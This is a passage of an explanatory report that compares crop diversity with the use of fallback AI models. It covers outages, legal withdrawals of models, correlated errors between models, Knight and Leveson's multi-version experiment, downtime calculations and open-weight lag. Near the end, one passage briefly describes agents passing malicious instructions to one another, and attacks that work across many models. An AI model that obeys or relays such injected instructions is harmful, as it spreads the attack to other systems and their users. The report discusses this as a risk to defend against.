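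Paying for this work is another collective action problem, because a country that finds a new race early also protects its neighbours and the countries that import their wheat. CGIAR, the research partnership to which CIMMYT belongs, has 27 programmes breeding for stem rust resistance in 35 countries. They protect about a third of the world's wheat area and depend on donors to continue.

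## What crop diversity suggests for fallback AI models

Many organisations now depend on a few AI models, much as wheat growers depend on a few resistance genes. These organisations use language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, to write software, answer customers and analyse documents. Most rent access from a handful of companies, so an outage, the withdrawal of a model or a shared flaw can affect thousands of organisations at once. The usual precaution is a fallback, a second model that can take over from the main one.

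Outages of AI services seem to be getting more common. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times its usual level. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that four AI services had 51 such days between them in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Part of the rise may reflect growth in users, because Ookla defined the usual level as the median for the whole 15-month period.

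On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which belong to three companies, failed at the same time. Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that this was unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre, which also affected partners that use the site. Nobody had confirmed a common cause.

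Models can also become unavailable for legal reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The Pentagon has separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company's challenge to that label failed (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

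### Crop methods and possible counterparts

Some published proposals for AI resemble methods that crop growers use. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with more than 20 AI agents. It recommends basing the agents on several models and adding conventional optimisation programs that use no language model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promises to keep its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend that public model leaderboards track which models make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) calls for similar audits of the models in use.

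The pairings with crop methods in this table are inferences, as are the practices without a named source:

| Crop method | Possible practice with AI models | Source of the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Multiline | put interchangeable models behind one interface | inference |
| Variety mixture | split a service's traffic among several models | *The Self Driving Portfolio*, for investment; otherwise inference |
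| Gene deployment | limit one model's share of a critical sector, such as hospitals | inference |
| Gene bank | preserve the weights of retired models | Anthropic |
| Disease surveillance | share incident reports among suppliers and users | inference |
| Disease surveillance | measure which models fail together | Kim and colleagues; *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* |

The multiline is the easiest of these to copy. Its lines look alike to the farmer but differ in resistance, and software can similarly call different models in the same way if they accept requests in the same format. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried a new Chinese model with a tool that works for any service compatible with OpenAI's interface. Switching between compatible models can take little more than changing the address and model name, although the answers may still differ in style and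 reliability.

A limit on market share would be much harder to introduce, because each hospital gains by choosing the best model while the benefit of variety goes mostly to others. Farmers who hold back from using the newest resistance gene face the same problem. A limit based only on brand names could also miss what the models have in common, just as East Germany's four barley mixtures had different names but largely the same resistance genes.

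### Whether different models make different mistakes

A fallback model has to work when the main model fails, just as a mixture needs varieties with different resistance. Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

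Random choice is a demanding standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But some pairs of models also agreed on their errors more often than others. In the first dataset, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of equal accuracy, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. In the second dataset, a shared company and a shared basic design together added about 14 points, and high accuracy added about 5. Choosing a fallback model from another developer may therefore help, but it does not guarantee different errors.

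In the first dataset, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A buyer could not have guessed from the models' names that they would make the same mistakes, just as a British farmer could not have guessed from the names Dawsum and Champion that both wheats relied on Yr15.

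Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They started from a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and full agreement, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, so a fallback accurate enough to replace the main model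 is also more likely to repeat its mistakes.

Studies from 2026 point the same way, though some of their figures probably overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth is

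n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. At 0.77, three models are worth only about 1.2. But even excellent forecasters make correlated errors. If two of them rightly give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, both are wrong by the same amount, with no flaw in common.

The same formula shows that several copies of one model are little better than one copy. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents using the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

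Combining models can still reduce errors considerably. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents wrote several versions of the same programs. Taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining different models gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and the result depended heavily on which models the researchers combined.

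Similar mistakes also matter more for some failures than for others. They make a second model less useful as a check on the first, but even two models with identical errors would protect well against an outage or a withdrawal if they ran in separate data centres under separate owners.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed having separate teams each write a version of a critical program, running all the versions together and accepting the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that independently written programs would fail independently.

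Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

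Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Several students, for example, accounted for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. The students had not copied each other, and programs from different universities shared failures. One likely reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

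Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded that several versions might still be more reliable than one, but that engineers should not calculate the benefit as if failures were independent. Language models have even more in common than those programs did, because developers train them on overlapping collections of text and sometimes build them from the same earlier model.

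### Why dilution does not apply to an outage

The dilution effect in variety mixtures builds up over generations of a fungus. A model outage does not spread, so dividing requests among models limits the share affected but has no cumulative effect. If half of a service's requests go to the model that fails, half of them fail at once.

Splitting traffic among models does not by itself reduce the average loss. Suppose four models each fail 1% of the time, always at different times. A service that uses one of them loses all its requests 1% of the time. A service that uses all four equally loses a quarter of its requests 4% of the time, so its average loss is the same. Smaller failures may still be easier to cope with, especially across a whole sector, since a hospital with a working system can help one without. To reduce the average loss, the service has to redirect requests from the failed model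 to the others.

If all of a failed supplier's customers redirect their requests at once, they could overload the remaining suppliers. Suppose three suppliers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of a sector's traffic. If the largest fails and its customers divide equally between the other two, each receives two-thirds more requests. A supplier without that much spare capacity could fail as well. With four equal suppliers, the failure of one would give each of the others only one-third more requests. This risk of overload is probably a better argument for limiting market shares than the comparison with dilution.

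Some AI failures could spread like a disease. One agent might send a malicious instruction to another, which might then pass it on. If only some models obeyed the instruction, mixing models could slow its spread. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that some attacks work on many models, and an attack that worked on every model in the mixture would be the equivalent of a complex race.

### A service with a main model and a fallback

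Suppose a service's main model is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and its fallback 2% of the time. The service switches instantly and is down only when neither model works. If the two fail independently, this happens 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of the time. If they share a data centre or a network, some failures will stop both:

| Arrangement | Hours without service per year |
|---|---|
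| Main model only | 88 |
| With fallback, no shared failures | 1.8 |
| With fallback, a tenth of the main model's downtime shared | 10 |
| With fallback, half of the main model's downtime shared | 44 |

Even a small shared cause of failure accounts for most of the remaining downtime. In the third case, halving the fallback's separate failures would cut downtime by less than one hour a year, while removing the shared cause would cut it by more than eight. The buyer should therefore check where each model runs before comparing their reliability. American maize growers faced a similar problem in 1970, when they had many hybrids to choose from but nearly all shared one cytoplasm.

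Wrong answers are harder to deal with, because the service gets no signal to switch models. Suppose it sends 10,000 requests to both models and compares the answers, and each model is wrong on 500. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 25 requests. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong on about 260, and the comparison won't detect the errors where both give the same wrong answer.

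### How far behind a fallback would be

To have a fallback that the supplier cannot withdraw, an organisation needs a model it can run itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and they cannot later switch off those copies. Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best models, which are closed.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this loss in time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

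An organisation that was satisfied with the best closed model in early September could therefore probably manage with Kimi in December. The gap is wider for those that want an American model, since the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag on a particular task can also be larger than the lag on an index, so each organisation would have to test the fallback on its own work.

The delay is far shorter than the years it takes to build a multiline, but an AI fallback also needs regular replacement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model had appeared.

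Price need not be an obstacle if the organisation rents the fallback. According to Willison, Kimi costs half as much per unit of text as Claude Opus 5.5, another leading closed model. Running Kimi independently takes a lot of hardware. According to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), the model has 3 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). Storing them at one byte each takes 3 terabytes of memory, or at least 15 specialised chips with 200 gigabytes each, and processing requests takes more. A smaller organisation might choose a smaller model that can handle only its most urgent work.

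### Why stored weights are not enough

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of those it uses heavily itself from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this a small, low-cost step, but still retires old models because, it says, the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public rise roughly in line with their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

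The company's reasons for the promise include research on older models, users who value them and the models' possible welfare, but it did not design the promise as a fallback scheme. The promise gives customers no right to get a retired model back, and it contains no mention of a copy outside the company. Seed at Svalbard was useful to ICARDA because it was far from Aleppo and ICARDA could withdraw it. Preserved weights would protect customers against a developer's failure only if someone else held a copy and had the right to run it.

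Stored model weights would still need suitable chips, compatible software and staff who know how to run the model. An old model may also lack recent knowledge or have weaknesses that attackers have since learned to exploit. Stored seed has a similar drawback, since it usually needs pre-breeding.

Gene banks germinate samples of stored seed to check that it is still viable. Operators could check a stored AI model in a similar way, by starting it on the emergency hardware and giving it current work. They could do this continuously by sending the fallback a share of normal traffic. If a service with 100,000 requests a day sent it 5% of them, that would test the fallback on 5,000 real tasks daily and give staff practice in running it. Staff would still need to rehearse a full switch, because a fallback that copes with 5% of the traffic may not cope with all of it.
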